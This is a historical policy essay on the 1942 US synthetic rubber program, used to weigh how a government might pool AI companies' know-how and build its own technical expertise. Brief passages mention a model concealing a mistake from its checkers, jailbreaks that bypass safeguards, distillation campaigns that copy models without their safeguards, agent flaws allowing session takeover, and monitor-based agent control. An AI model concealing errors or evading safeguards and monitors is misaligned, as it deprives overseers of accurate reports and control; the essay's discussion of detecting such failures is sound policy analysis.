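Little of what gives an AI company its lead is patented, so an AI program would need to buy few licenses. It would have to begin by persuading companies to share their secrets with one another, and sharing know-how was the part of the rubber arrangement that worked worst. Once a company shares a secret, it cannot take it back the way it can end a license.

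Sharing a model's weights would give away more than any other kind of sharing, and would be close to a merger between the companies. A government usually doesn't need them to do this, because its testers can study a model on the developer's own computers and another company can learn from the results without having a copy of the model.

Training methods are closer to the tire recipes. They include how to choose and mix data, which settings keep a long training run stable, and which promising ideas failed. An engineer could explain some of this in an afternoon. Sharing it would save companies from repeating expensive experiments, but it would also help the slower ones catch up. The leaders would want something in return, and a flat fee would probably not satisfy a company that thought its method was worth billions.

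Data raises a different problem, because much of it belongs to other people. A company may have a license to train on a publisher's archive but not to share it with a competitor. Sharing customers' conversations also raises privacy questions. Companies could more easily share data they had made themselves, such as examples of attempts to misuse a model.

A chip cannot be copied, and only one company can use it at a time, so pooling chips would resemble the 1942 plan to move idle refinery equipment between oil companies. The companies would fight over allocation, but their secrets would be at much less risk. The companies could set aside some computing time for joint safety tests without revealing how they train their models.

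The case for sharing is strongest for evaluation results and incident reports. If one company finds that its model has concealed a mistake from the people checking its work, the others can look for the same behavior. The first company loses little by telling them, though it may worry about embarrassment and lawsuits. Sharing still requires some care. If test questions get into training data, a good score no longer means much. A detailed account of a failed safeguard can also help someone get around it.

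The boundary between safety and commercial advantage would cause arguments. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. In 1942 the tire companies were willing to release general information but held back whatever was specific to tires. An AI company could similarly share general findings about safety and withhold the details that make them useful.

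### More holders, more ways to lose a secret

Sharing also makes theft easier. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of six companies has a 5 percent chance in any year of losing a given secret to a spy. If only one company holds the secret, the risk is 5 percent. If all six hold it and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses it is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26 percent.

If government help with security cut each company's risk to 2.5 percent, the combined risk would still be about 14 percent. The real figures are unknown, and a spy would probably target the weakest company instead of choosing at random. The added risk could easily outweigh the benefit of sharing a training method that a foreign rival badly wants, but it usually would not outweigh the benefit of sharing a report of a safety failure.

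In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but a competitor can use the technique to copy abilities that took another company years to develop. The copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

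American security agencies have since described the practice as much broader. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese companies and says distillation is core to their development strategy. The companies' targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes operators who manipulated its models into reproducing protected reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database. But Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defenses have cut the amount of data distillers collect from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent.

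These campaigns show that any pool would have determined enemies, but not that it would leak, because they work through products that the companies sell to the public. They are also one of the best arguments for sharing. According to the three agencies, the Chinese companies deliberately spread their requests across several providers so that nobody sees the whole pattern. An AI company that looks only at its own traffic may see a few odd accounts, but companies that compare records may recognize a campaign.

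### What rivals already share

The companies have begun to make such comparisons through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they set up in 2023. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), listed six members in testimony to Congress in June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about risks particular to advanced AI.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorized access to it, and members may share who is behind an attack and how it works. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

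The members have used the agreement to share security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google started using the Forum to exchange methods for detecting distillation, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, an online guide for business customers that cites Bloomberg. The benefits are hard to judge from outside because the Forum has good reasons not to publish working jailbreaks.

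The arrangement is voluntary and cautious in scope. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers to define what rivals could tell one another. The agreement leaves out weights, training methods and training data. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections for those who share. It also described how a developer might voluntarily brief the government on a new capability or on early results from red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The kind of legal clearance section 708 offers could reassure the companies' lawyers, but it would not oblige anyone to share more.

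The Forum is structured much more like the GR-S committee than like Weidlein's office. Large companies with similar problems talk directly to one another, and each has something to offer. The Forum may also have the committee's weakness. The security agencies listed Grok among the models that Chinese companies had distilled, but its developer, xAI, was not among the six members Meserole named. A smaller company with a powerful model and a small security staff could need the Forum's warnings more than its members do.

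Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a separate body to set safety standards, which they hope to launch by early 2027. They intend to do this without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The three companies can move faster than a federal agency and know far more about their own models. But other developers may have to meet standards that their largest competitors wrote based on test results that only those competitors have seen.

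A government could improve on this without starting a new pool. It could make its help with security or electricity conditional on members sharing incident reports and safety tests with every developer of advanced models, including new ones. It would also need its own engineers, who would be allowed to see what each company had learned, so that a newcomer could bring them a problem without knowing who had solved it. Some of Weidlein's rules would be worth keeping for the most valuable training methods. Although it spreads knowledge poorly, requiring a company to explain why it needs a particular secret is a sensible way to guard against theft, provided someone competent has time to read the request.

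## Who made the technical decisions

In early 1942 Rubber Reserve had to decide what to make its butadiene from, and most of the engineers who could advise it worked for companies with a process to sell. It chose mainly petroleum. In April, it planned to use alcohol for only 40,000 tons of a GR-S program of nearly 700,000. By the end of May, after Senate hearings, alcohol's share had risen to 220,000 tons. The increase was fortunate, because the program depended on the alcohol plants through 1943. The episode is a good test of whether a state can direct companies that know more than it does.

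### What each side could show

Rubber Reserve calculated that large petroleum plants would be 50 percent cheaper than production from grain alcohol, according to American Affairs, and early in 1942 Standard Oil announced a refining process expected to lower the cost further. Alcohol also seemed scarce, because explosives factories needed it and much of the molasses used to make it had to cross waters where German submarines were hunting ships. In 1940, about 88 million of the country's 138 million gallons of industrial alcohol had come from molasses.

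The alcohol process had the better record, since Russia, Poland and Germany had used it commercially for years, while Standard was designing its main butadiene process from a few laboratory tests. The government already had the grain in storage, and whisky distillers had spare equipment because their output had fallen from 276 million gallons of spirits in 1936 to an annual rate of 164 million in 1940.

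TIME's *The Die Is Cast* (1942) objected that alcohol was a cheaper source of rubber than petroleum only if the wheat was counted as free. Solo thinks the wheat was nearly free in 1942. The government had already paid for it and had no better use for it, so its market price was a poor measure of what the war effort would lose by using it. A peacetime business would have been right to prefer petroleum on cost, but the government badly needed rubber in 1943 and could afford to overpay.

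The oil companies also disagreed among themselves. At a meeting in Ickes's office on January 12, several of them warned that butylene was too scarce to supply both rubber and aviation gasoline, and wanted to make rubber from butane, which was plentiful. Standard and its associates preferred to build new refining units that would yield more butylene, which the government could then shift between fuel and rubber as the war required. Standard had a good argument and won the dispute, but both sides had royalties at stake and no government office could judge between them.

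The amount of equipment needed should have been the easiest point to settle, because steel can be measured in tons. George Johnson, a public power engineer from Nebraska who wanted to make rubber from grain, gave the Rubber Survey Committee figures taken from the companies' applications for materials. TIME had published very different figures a month earlier. Both sets appear below, scaled to plants making 100,000 tons of butadiene a year.

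| | Petroleum (Johnson, in Solo) | Alcohol (Johnson, in Solo) | Petroleum (TIME) | Alcohol (TIME) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steel, tons | 121,763 | 5,120 | about 30,000 | about 30,000 |
| Copper, tons | 5,853 | 1,712 | almost none | 2,700 |
| Compressors, horsepower | 58,633 | 4,000 | 8,900 | 16,900 |

Johnson's figures made the petroleum plants look like a reckless use of steel, while the magazine's made alcohol look worse because it needed copper, the scarcest metal. Much of the gap probably comes from comparing different plants. Johnson's alcohol figures seem to be for a Polish process that was simpler than Union Carbide's, and the oil companies had padded their early requests. Jack Madigan, who ran construction, had to call them in and make them list every vessel and compressor. Phillips Petroleum cut its request by about half after Rubber Reserve ordered it to stop work. Rubber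 Reserve had no independent engineers, though a few could have sorted this out in a week or two.

### Good judgment or bad advice

American Affairs reports that historians disagree about why the government favored petroleum. Some think officials made a reasonable choice given what they knew, because petroleum was cheaper, alcohol was scarce, and molasses shipments were at risk. Others think the oil industry outwitted a government that had no experts of its own. Rubber Reserve had no formal technical staff until May 1942.

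The defense is quite convincing on why petroleum got the larger share, but less so on why alcohol got only about 6 percent, because that figure depended on an estimate of the alcohol supply that turned out to be badly wrong. It also assumes that somebody compared the processes, and Solo found little sign of this. When the government expanded the program in January, it let companies choose their own methods. Koppers, which was to make 40,000 tons of butadiene, chose to start from benzol, a coal product already in very short supply. Rubber Reserve canceled the project five months later because of the shortage.

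Outsiders got much less of a hearing. Eugene Houdry, one of the world's most respected refining engineers, offered a one-step method for turning butane into butadiene. Stanley Crossland of Rubber Reserve suggested that Phillips might like to look at it, which left the decision to a company that had its own process. The Publicker company of Philadelphia was promoting the Polish process, whose inventor had escaped to America. When senators asked Jesse Jones what he would do if Publicker told him it could build quickly and with little scarce material, he said he wouldn't believe it.

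Donald Nelson of the War Production Board told the Rubber Survey Committee that he was still dealing with a dentist who claimed he could make natural rubber but wouldn't explain how. An official who cannot judge a proposal has to either turn nearly everyone away, as Jones did, or chase every claim, as Nelson did.

### How the government found more alcohol

On February 20, Senator Guy Gillette of Iowa accused the United States Industrial Alcohol Corporation of using its influence in the War Production Board to block new alcohol plants. He claimed that Standard Oil controlled the alcohol industry and was part of the scheme. Gillette was not neutral. In a confidential profile for the British Foreign Office, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described his devotion to the corn interest as almost religious. But from March to July, his committee heard public testimony from people the agencies had turned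 away, with Johnson as the first witness.

Early in May, the Board's chemicals branch announced that the country could make 540 million gallons of alcohol a year, up from its previous figure of 280 million. Solo cannot explain how the Board had overlooked so much capacity, but the timing suggests that officials had not looked very hard until senators started asking.

The new figure made a large alcohol program possible. GR-S is about three-quarters butadiene, so making 220,000 long tons of it takes roughly 165,000 tons of butadiene. Two molecules of alcohol (molecular weight 46) make one of butadiene (54), so each ton of butadiene takes at least 92/54, or about 1.7, tons of alcohol. The program would therefore need about 95 million gallons of alcohol if the plants wasted nothing, and real plants waste a good deal. That much would have been very hard to spare from 280 million gallons, with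 explosives factories competing for it, but was fairly easy to spare from 540 million.

On May 24 the government assigned Rubber Reserve enough alcohol for the 220,000 tons. Solo says this mostly replaced plants that would have used butane, some already under construction. TIME presented it as a way to fill the gap left when targets rose beyond what the refineries could supply. Both accounts may be partly right, since the program was both growing and changing.

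The butane plants were in trouble anyway. On May 15 Chaim Weizmann, the chemist who later became Israel's first president, met Rubber Reserve's advisers, who assured him that butane would work. Weizmann predicted that they would abandon it within weeks, and they did. He was offering his own process, which started from grain, and later blamed the oil companies for its rejection. Solo found no evidence that anyone had competently evaluated the process.

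The additional alcohol did not satisfy the farm states. On July 22 Congress passed the Rubber Supply Act, the bill for a separate farm-alcohol agency. The agency would have answered only to Congress and had first claim on any equipment and materials it needed. An alcohol plant would have got steel ahead of a shipyard, even if the Navy needed the ship far more urgently than the country needed more rubber.

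Roosevelt vetoed the bill mainly for this reason. He conceded, however, that officials might have made serious mistakes in the existing program through misinformation or even partiality. He promised to establish the facts and make them public, and appointed the Rubber Survey Committee to do so.

Congress was right to challenge the alcohol estimate but should not have tried to run the program. Solo similarly thinks congressional committees are a poor place to plan an industry, but he credits them with forcing the changes that saved this one. Although most of the people who complained were as self-interested as the companies they attacked, their complaints brought out facts that officials would otherwise have missed.

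### "Weidlein, Crossland, and then me"

On August 19, Bernard Baruch, James Conant and Karl Compton asked Jones who made the technical decisions. He said the recommendations went from Edward Weidlein, the part-time adviser, to Crossland and then to him. Jones knew nothing about the technical side and had not even known that rubber could come from alcohol ("I thought that all you could do with alcohol was to drink it"). He backed whatever the two men recommended and took public responsibility for it.

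Conant tried several times to find out from Jones what happened when experts disagreed. Jones replied that they didn't, and that if his people and Ickes's ever fell out, "the boys" would settle it themselves. The quarrel over the quickie butadiene program had begun six months earlier. Conant also pointed out that Dow was then the largest maker of butadiene from oil but had no butadiene plant in the program. Jones assumed the technicians had decided this. Du Pont had long experience with a similar rubber, and Compton asked why nobody had consulted the company about polymerization. Jones supposed nobody had thought to ask.

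A Senate committee had earlier asked Jones for the names of the technicians who advised him. His staff drew up a list of about 100. Jones could not see how 100 people could confer, so he sent about 30 of the names, and the chairman reprimanded him.

Jones did give the Gillette committee full credit for the shift to alcohol. "When the fire got hot, the boys found alcohol," he said.

Nelson testified the next day and was better informed, but he also depended on Weidlein. Conant asked him whether making rubber from butylene would take fuel from military aircraft. Nelson said he relied on Weidlein for that, and that Weidlein worked with technical committees from the oil companies. Jones relied on Weidlein too, and on Ickes's staff, who were mostly concerned with the oil industry. A question about whether Standard's process was a wise choice could therefore pass through three government offices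 and end up with the oil companies.

The government was more capable in finance than in engineering. Solo notes that nobody seems to have complained that the RFC was soft on prices, fees or ownership. Jones and his staff were experienced bankers who would not have taken a company's word on an interest rate, but they accepted the companies' engineering claims because they had no way to check them.

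### Arnold's clique and Solo's reply

Thurman Arnold of the Justice Department thought the companies were deliberately using this weakness. In July 1942 he sent the Attorney General a memorandum about officials who had been connected with Catalytic Research Associates, a group of oil and engineering companies, including I.G. Farben, that had agreed in August 1939 to share refining patents. Arnold claimed that every decision on which experts disagreed had gone in Standard Oil's favor, and that companies outside the group had won contracts only after public pressure. He warned that rubber production would probably fall short in 1943 for lack of butadiene. Plants that Goodyear and Goodrich had already finished were running at 10 percent of capacity because they could not get enough butadiene.

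Arnold was right about the shortage, but he admitted that his evidence of a plot was circumstantial. He concluded more cautiously that, at the very least, former members of the group appeared to be influencing decisions, and that the government needed a check by experts with no ties to the group.

Solo read the same records and found no conspiracy. In his view, the companies dominated the program because they had created it when no government agency had the initiative or the knowledge to do so. He thinks they deserve credit for this, but that it was dangerous for the government to leave wartime planning to them.

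This is the more plausible account. Standard had done more of the engineering than most of its critics, so decisions would often have gone its way even if every official had been honest and neutral. It also fits how the experts disagreed. Solo could not find a Standard engineer who preferred Houdry's process, or an engineer at Sun Oil, Houdry's sponsor, who preferred Standard's. These engineers were competent and probably believed what they said, but they had spent their careers on one company's methods and judged new ones by what would suit that company.

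A staff memorandum to the Rubber Survey Committee shows how engineering firms' ties to the oil companies could affect a plant without any scheming. Madigan wanted to know whether he was building for the postwar market or for seven or eight years' use, because the answer would determine how much steel he needed. The firms that drew up the plans had worked for the oil companies for years and expected more work from them afterwards, but they expected only this one job from the government. They were used to building for the long term with ample safety margins, and found it hard to learn to build fast and cheaply. So the government could end up using scarce steel to build a refinery suited to peacetime and better than the war required.

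### The same trouble with carbon black

Makers of carbon black, the fine soot that strengthens tire rubber, had at least as much influence over officials. *Industrial Transitions in the Black* (2021), a history based on the wartime records of the carbon black program, finds that industry dominated its relations with the government. The War Production Board could not resolve disputes between the carbon black and synthetic rubber industries, or even report on them effectively. It also failed to resist the carbon black companies' control over prices, product specifications and the approval of government-funded plants.

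This is useful evidence because it can't be attributed to Jones or Standard Oil. Even the Board, with its wider powers, gave way to the companies. But the study does not treat the result as a simple failure. The companies used government research, orders and construction contracts to apply their own discoveries, and moved to much more efficient production. An industry that gets its way may still build good plants, but the government can't tell whether it could have had them sooner or on better terms.

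### What the Rubber Survey Committee changed

Conant, Compton and Baruch were scathing about how the government had made its decisions. Despite many inquiries, they could not determine who had been responsible for much of what had happened in the previous eight months. They found that people without technical training had made technical decisions, sometimes without consulting the subordinates whose job was to know. They also criticized the government for relying on Weidlein and company committees to guide an investment of more than $600 million. Weidlein had asked more than once for a proper staff.

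Jones was still annoyed about the committee's criticism when he wrote his memoirs. He protested that the rubber, oil and chemical industries had lent him most of their experts free of charge. Solo points out that this misses the criticism, because the committee knew Jones had experts but wanted him to have independent ones.

The committee's main remedy was a single administrator with a technical division under him. Jeffers, who got the job, called the report his "chart and Bible", according to American Affairs. The committee also recommended making more neoprene and more of a rubber substitute called Thiokol. As a concession to the farm states, it recommended a plant near the grain fields that would make 27,000 tons of butadiene a year, but advised waiting about six months before building it. By then the political pressure had eased, and the Rubber Director dropped the plant.

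The committee did not change the chosen processes. It expected better ones to appear before the plants had made much rubber, but it told the future administrator to "bull the present program through." Nelson had given similar advice, as had Ferdinand Eberstadt, the chairman of the Army and Navy Munitions Board, who wrote that the die was cast. Builders had already ordered compressors and vessels for particular designs, and a change would have delayed the work by months. Although the committee had just condemned Rubber Reserve, it left the agency in charge of construction and finance.

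This greatly limited what Jeffers could do as Rubber Director. He could demand steel and compressors from other war programs, and he was good at that. Solo describes the position as little more than chief expediter, and doubts that the new technical division could have influenced policy much after the committee froze the processes. Freezing them was probably right in September. Independent experts would have been far more useful in January, when Koppers was choosing benzol and the government thought it had half as much alcohol as it did.

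Five weeks was enough time for the committee to expose bad administration but not to recheck every number in a new industry, so it still relied partly on the people it was investigating. Rubber Reserve's experts told it that tires and other products would need no more than 10 percent natural rubber. By the end of the war they needed about 30 percent, and Solo thinks a correct estimate would have changed the committee's whole view of the stockpile. Officials in Ickes's office said that rubber would cut into aviation gasoline by only about 1 percent. The committee concluded that any conflict between the two programs need not become serious, but the conflict later delayed several butadiene plants.

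### Whether governments now have their own experts

Governments today know more about AI than Rubber Reserve knew about butadiene. Britain founded what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023, and by 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. The institute and its American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have both tested models before release under agreements with their developers.

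Some of these tests have changed products. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American center had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker could have used them to take control of the user's session. OpenAI fixed both within one business day. By contrast, Crossland had nobody to test Houdry's process in 1942.

But OpenAI had every reason to fix those weaknesses. The decision about butadiene was harder because some company would lose a large contract whatever the answer. An AI program would face similar choices. Suppose one company wants to control its AI agents by training them differently, while another wants a second model to watch everything its agents do. Each says its method is safer and takes less computing power, and the government has to decide which one every company must adopt.

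Government testers could try to make both systems misbehave and compare the results, which would be an advantage over 1942. They would find it much harder to check what each method would cost in a model ten times larger, or whether a company had quietly tried its rival's method and found that it worked. To do that, they would need records of failed experiments and help from people who had trained very large models. Nearly all of those people work for the companies, and a company that grants access voluntarily can decide which records to show.

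The evaluators that the SAFE AI Act would place inside the companies could solve part of this problem. Officials would need more knowledge to set the act's limits on capability growth than to find a flaw in a finished product, because they would have to predict what a model will be able to do before anyone has trained it. If Congress gave the center the power to set limits without the staff to do it, the center would probably have to ask the companies where the limits should be.

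Hiring evaluators from the AI companies would help, but it carries the risk that Madigan saw in his engineering firms. An evaluator who hopes to return to a leading AI company has a reason not to annoy it. Even an evaluator who doesn't plan to return may trust the methods learned there. A government could reduce the risk by recruiting from several rival companies and from universities, and by never letting people from one company judge a dispute alone.

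An AI agency could also make better use of the companies' rivalry. In 1942 Houdry and Seagram, the distilling company, took out newspaper advertisements to complain that Rubber Reserve had ignored them. The AI agency could instead give such critics a regular hearing. Each company would submit its estimates in the same form, and its rivals and outside researchers would look for errors. A small government staff could then demand the underlying records and publish the reasons for its decision. The companies would object to revealing so much to one another, and the agency would have to keep some of the evidence secret. Even so, this procedure would probably have caught the benzol mistake before Koppers spent five months on it.

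Some of the work needs no special insight into AI. The most damaging error of early 1942 was a wrong estimate of how much alcohol the country could make. In an AI emergency, the equivalent number might be how much computing power the companies could spare for safety tests, and officials could start estimating it now.

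## Whether the rubber arrived in time, and at what cost

Synthetic rubber came about a year late. The Rubber Survey Committee expected 1943 to be the critical year of the war, but American plants that year made little more than a third of the synthetic rubber it had called for. By the middle of 1944 they were making more than the tire factories could use. The Allies had meanwhile put off the invasion of France from 1943 to 1944, and the disaster the committee feared did not happen.

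### Targets and output

All figures are in long tons.

| Year and product | Target or forecast | Output | Output as share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943, GR-S | 450,000 | 181,470 | 40% |
| 1943, butyl | 62,000 | 1,373 | 2% |
| 1943, neoprene and others | 84,000 | 34,392 | 41% |
| 1943, all synthetic rubber | 596,000 | 217,235 | 36% |
| 1944, all synthetic rubber | 956,000 | about 770,000 | 81% |
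| 1945, GR-S | none set | about 725,000 | – |

The targets come from the report by Conant and colleagues. The 1943 output comes from Solo, who rounds the butyl target to 60,000 tons. The 1945 figure is his calculation of how much GR-S could be made from that year's butadiene.

Solo treats 450,000 tons of GR-S as an instruction, which is a little unfair, because the committee expected about 400,000 and thought 450,000 possible if everything went well. It also warned that a 120-day delay could cut the combined output of GR-S and neoprene to less than half of the 425,000 tons it hoped for, and that is roughly what happened. The 596,000-ton target also included 54,000 tons of Thiokol, a substitute meant for retreading car tires. The government suspended the Thiokol program in March 1943 because it had enough reclaimed rubber. Without Thiokol, the target would have been 542,000 tons, and the plants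 would have reached about 40 percent of it.

Even by this more lenient measure, production in 1943 fell badly short. The committee had warned that with less than 200,000 tons of GR-S the country would not have enough rubber for its military needs, and the plants made 181,470. To get through the year, the country drew down its natural rubber and used less, and officials drastically cut military allocations and exports. The country ended the year with 139,594 tons of natural rubber, compared with the 224,000 the committee had forecast. The committee thought factories needed at least 120,000 tons to keep working, so the real reserve was about 20,000 tons.

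American Affairs reports that American production rose from 230 tons in 1941 to over a million in 1945. The second number must be capacity, meaning what the plants could have made in a year at full output. Even if the neoprene and butyl plants had produced the 69,000 and 132,000 tons the committee planned, adding 725,000 tons of GR-S would give only 926,000 tons. Engineers had also cut the butyl plans by about half.

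Capacity figures also make 1943 look better than it was. When the alcohol plant at Institute, West Virginia, officially opened that year, Time reported that plants with 250,000 tons of annual capacity would be in production within the month. But a plant that opens in July can produce at most half its annual capacity by the end of the year, and new plants seldom run at full capacity at first.

### Alcohol carried the program

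Butadiene was the bottleneck in 1943, and most of it came from alcohol. Solo gives these figures in short tons.

| Source of butadiene | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 129,685 | 361,731 |
| Petroleum | 27,750 | 195,874 |
| Total | 157,435 | 557,605 |
| Alcohol's share | 82% | 65% |

Elsewhere Solo writes that the alcohol plants alone made 157,435 tons in 1943, and he gives 27,750 tons for petroleum. The first figure is almost certainly a slip, because his table adds up only if 157,435 is the total.

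For 1944 as a whole, Solo's figure of 65 percent from alcohol is more likely to be right than Samuelson's 80 percent. Field (2026), in *The World War II US Rubber Famine*, reports that alcohol plants had made 321,370 of the 425,360 tons produced by the end of June 1944, or about 76 percent. Their share then fell as more petroleum plants opened.

The alcohol plants ran with very little trouble. All three of the large ones opened in 1943, and some ran at up to 213 percent of their rated capacity. In August 1944 they were producing at a rate of 412,544 tons a year, nearly twice what their designers had promised. The air forces were flying more missions than planned that summer, and officials could divert butylene from rubber to aviation gasoline because the alcohol plants could make up the difference.

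The three largest petroleum plants did not start until 1944. Competition with aviation fuel, which the committee had thought need not become serious, caused part of the delay. In February 1943 the Rubber Director's office reported that the fuel program needed isobutylene, the main ingredient of butyl rubber, more urgently than the rubber program did. By November, shortages of workers and parts were holding up both the butadiene plants and the refinery units that were to supply them.

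Some processes also worked badly at full scale. Phillips Petroleum's plant, which used butane, never exceeded 60 percent of its rated capacity in 1944 or 71 percent in 1945. A plant in Toledo using Eugene Houdry's method opened in June 1944 and reached 60 percent the following year. Standard Oil's butylene process was the least troublesome of the petroleum methods, but the company's butyl plants did poorly. The first butyl unit started up at Baton Rouge in early 1943 and soon needed extensive redesign, and Standard did not find a satisfactory way to run it until June 1944.

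The quickie butadiene plan also disappointed. Work began nearly a year after Ickes's officials proposed the plan, and by then refineries were too busy to spare good equipment or staff. The Rubber Director's office concluded that secondhand machinery had been a false economy, because operators had to shut plants down to replace it.

### What alcohol cost

In 1945, butadiene made from alcohol cost 41 cents a pound and butadiene made from petroleum cost 10.5 cents, a difference of $610 a short ton. At those prices, the alcohol butadiene made in 1943 and 1944 cost about $300 million more than the same amount from petroleum would have. That is more than two-fifths of what the government spent on building all 51 plants.

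Rubber Reserve had estimated that butadiene made from petroleum would cost 50 percent less than butadiene made from alcohol. Once the petroleum plants were working, the saving was nearly 75 percent, so its preference for petroleum was sound in the long run. But in 1943 the country could not get enough petroleum butadiene at any price. The price of alcohol also overstates what the war effort gave up to get it, since much of the grain used was surplus from the Depression. Paying $300 million more to get rubber a year sooner was worthwhile in the middle of the war, though it would not have been afterwards.

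### A third of the Manhattan Project, or all of it

The estimate of a third covers only construction, while Field's also includes two years of running costs, based on a round figure in Jesse Jones's memoirs:

$700 million + (730 × $2 million) = $2.16 billion

That is about what the atomic bomb cost. *World War II*, a history page from NIST, the federal measurement agency, also says the country spent as much on rubber as on the bomb, but gives no breakdown.

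Field's total is the fairer comparison, because the usual figure for the Manhattan Project includes the cost of running its plants as well as building them. But his total leaves out the money the government recovered by reselling much of the rubber, so the final cost to taxpayers was lower. The wartime plants made about 3 billion pounds of rubber, at 72 cents a pound with construction included and 49 cents without it. Natural rubber had sold for about 20 cents a pound before the war. The 72-cent figure overstates the cost, because it assigns the full cost of construction to wartime output, although most of the plants kept running for years afterwards.

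### Whether the war effort would have stalled

American Affairs calls the program a triumph and argues that without it the Allied war effort would have stalled by 1944. The Foundation for American Innovation credits synthetic rubber with saving the country from defeat.

The stock figures support the view that the rubber arrived in time. American factories had about 44,000 tons of synthetic rubber left over at the start of 1944, so they had used at least 173,000 tons of the 1943 output. Replacing that with natural rubber would have emptied the stockpile of 139,594 tons before the end of 1943. Deeper cuts in civilian use might have stretched it by some months, but not through 1944, when the country consumed 710,783 tons of natural and synthetic rubber. The committee thought an industry of this size would normally take a dozen years to build, but this one was producing on a large scale within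 about two and a half years of Pearl Harbor.

This shows that the country needed a synthetic rubber program once Japan had taken the plantations, but not that it needed one so large. Solo points out that the first 200,000 tons a year might be of incalculable value to the war while the 800,000th ton might be of no value, yet the committee presented the program as all or nothing. In 1943 Germany fought with about 144,000 metric tons of rubber, more than a third of it reclaimed. Solo concedes that the comparison is rough, because Germany had built up its forces before the war, had much shorter supply lines and depended less on cars and trucks.

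The events of 1944 support him. Stocks of synthetic rubber more than doubled in the first half of the year, from 43,806 to 104,495 tons, because manufacturers could not use it as fast as planned. Synthetic rubber took longer to mix than natural rubber, and from January to August manufacturers were short of mixing machinery. After that they were short of workers. In early 1945 a shortage of carbon black forced them to cut production from seven days a week to six. Natural rubber, which the heaviest tires still needed, was running out at the same time.

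### Whether a later invasion saved the program

Solo calls the program a failure by its own standards and credits "the fortunate turn of world events" with keeping it from ending in tragedy. When the committee reported in September 1942, it had to allow for a full-scale invasion of France the following spring. The Soviet victory at Stalingrad then made a Soviet collapse much less likely, and the Allies postponed the invasion. Solo thinks this gave the rubber program more than a year of extra time. He doubts that any petroleum-based rubber would ever have been made if the invasion had come in 1943.

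Solo is right that the plants were not ready for the year that mattered most in the plan. But he gives too little weight to the government's reasons for the delay. Officials delayed some plants in favor of programs they considered more urgent, such as aviation fuel. If the Allies had been committed to landing in France in 1943, officials might well have given rubber more steel and workers. This would have hurt other programs that an invasion needed, so it is hard to say whether the army would have been better off.

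Solo's harshest charge is that nearly all the petroleum plants were a waste as far as the war was concerned. Annual butadiene production reached its wartime peak of 575,482 short tons in 1945. At their August 1944 rate, the alcohol plants could have supplied 412,544 tons of that. Solo concludes that the country needed only another 163,000 tons of capacity, but it built petroleum plants rated at 415,500 tons.

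This calculation relies heavily on hindsight. In 1942 no one knew that the alcohol plants could run at nearly twice their rating for a year. They would have needed at least 213 million gallons of alcohol a year, about two-fifths of the capacity that officials had found only that May. If the additional plants had used petroleum and run at 60 percent of their rating, like Phillips's, supplying 163,000 tons would have taken about 272,000 tons of rated capacity. On that assumption roughly a third of the petroleum capacity was surplus, which still took a great deal of steel and machinery from the war economy.

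### Whether the shortage was avoidable

Field thinks the country should never have depended so heavily on synthetic rubber. He argues that it could have bought more natural rubber before the war, grown its own, or started on synthetic rubber earlier.

His boldest alternative is an extra stockpile of natural rubber equal to what the synthetic plants later made, about 1.34 million long tons. The rubber would have cost $600 million at 20 cents a pound, and storage about $180 million more. The total of $780 million compares with the $2.16 billion he counts for synthetic rubber. Factories would also have found natural rubber easier to work with.

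The cost argument is very strong. The price could have more than tripled, to 66 cents a pound, before the stockpile cost as much as the synthetic program. Getting the rubber would have been harder than paying for it. In 1939 the United States used 591,000 tons, about half of the world's output, so Field's extra stock was more than the world produced in a year. The plantations had spare capacity, but rubber keeps for only three to five years and ships were scarce. The government would have had to start buying huge amounts by about 1939, when Congress was willing to authorize only $100 million over four years for all strategic materials.

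A smaller stockpile was much more realistic. In June 1941 the Office of Production Management set a target of 1.2 million tons, about 566,000 more than the country ever held. The extra rubber would have cost about $250 million and covered the 1943 shortfall in GR-S twice over. Singapore fell eight months later, so it was probably already too late to get all of it, but the government could have got more than it did. The Navy and the Maritime Commission wanted ships to unload rubber in San Francisco and return to Asia for more. Jones would not pay for rail freight across the country, so the ships went on through the Panama Canal to New York. When a fire in Massachusetts destroyed more than 15,000 tons that October, he reportedly said, "Good thing we had it insured," but the insurance money could not replace the rubber once Japan controlled the plantations.

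Field's second proposal concerns guayule, the desert shrub. In 1930 the Army sent Major Dwight Eisenhower to inspect a company growing it in California and Texas. He warned that the country would soon run short of rubber if an enemy cut the sea routes, and proposed subsidizing 400,000 acres, enough for about 71,400 tons of rubber a year. Field calculates that if planting had begun in 1935, the first harvest would have come in 1939. Five harvests by the end of 1943 would have yielded 357,000 tons, again more than the 1943 shortfall in GR-S.

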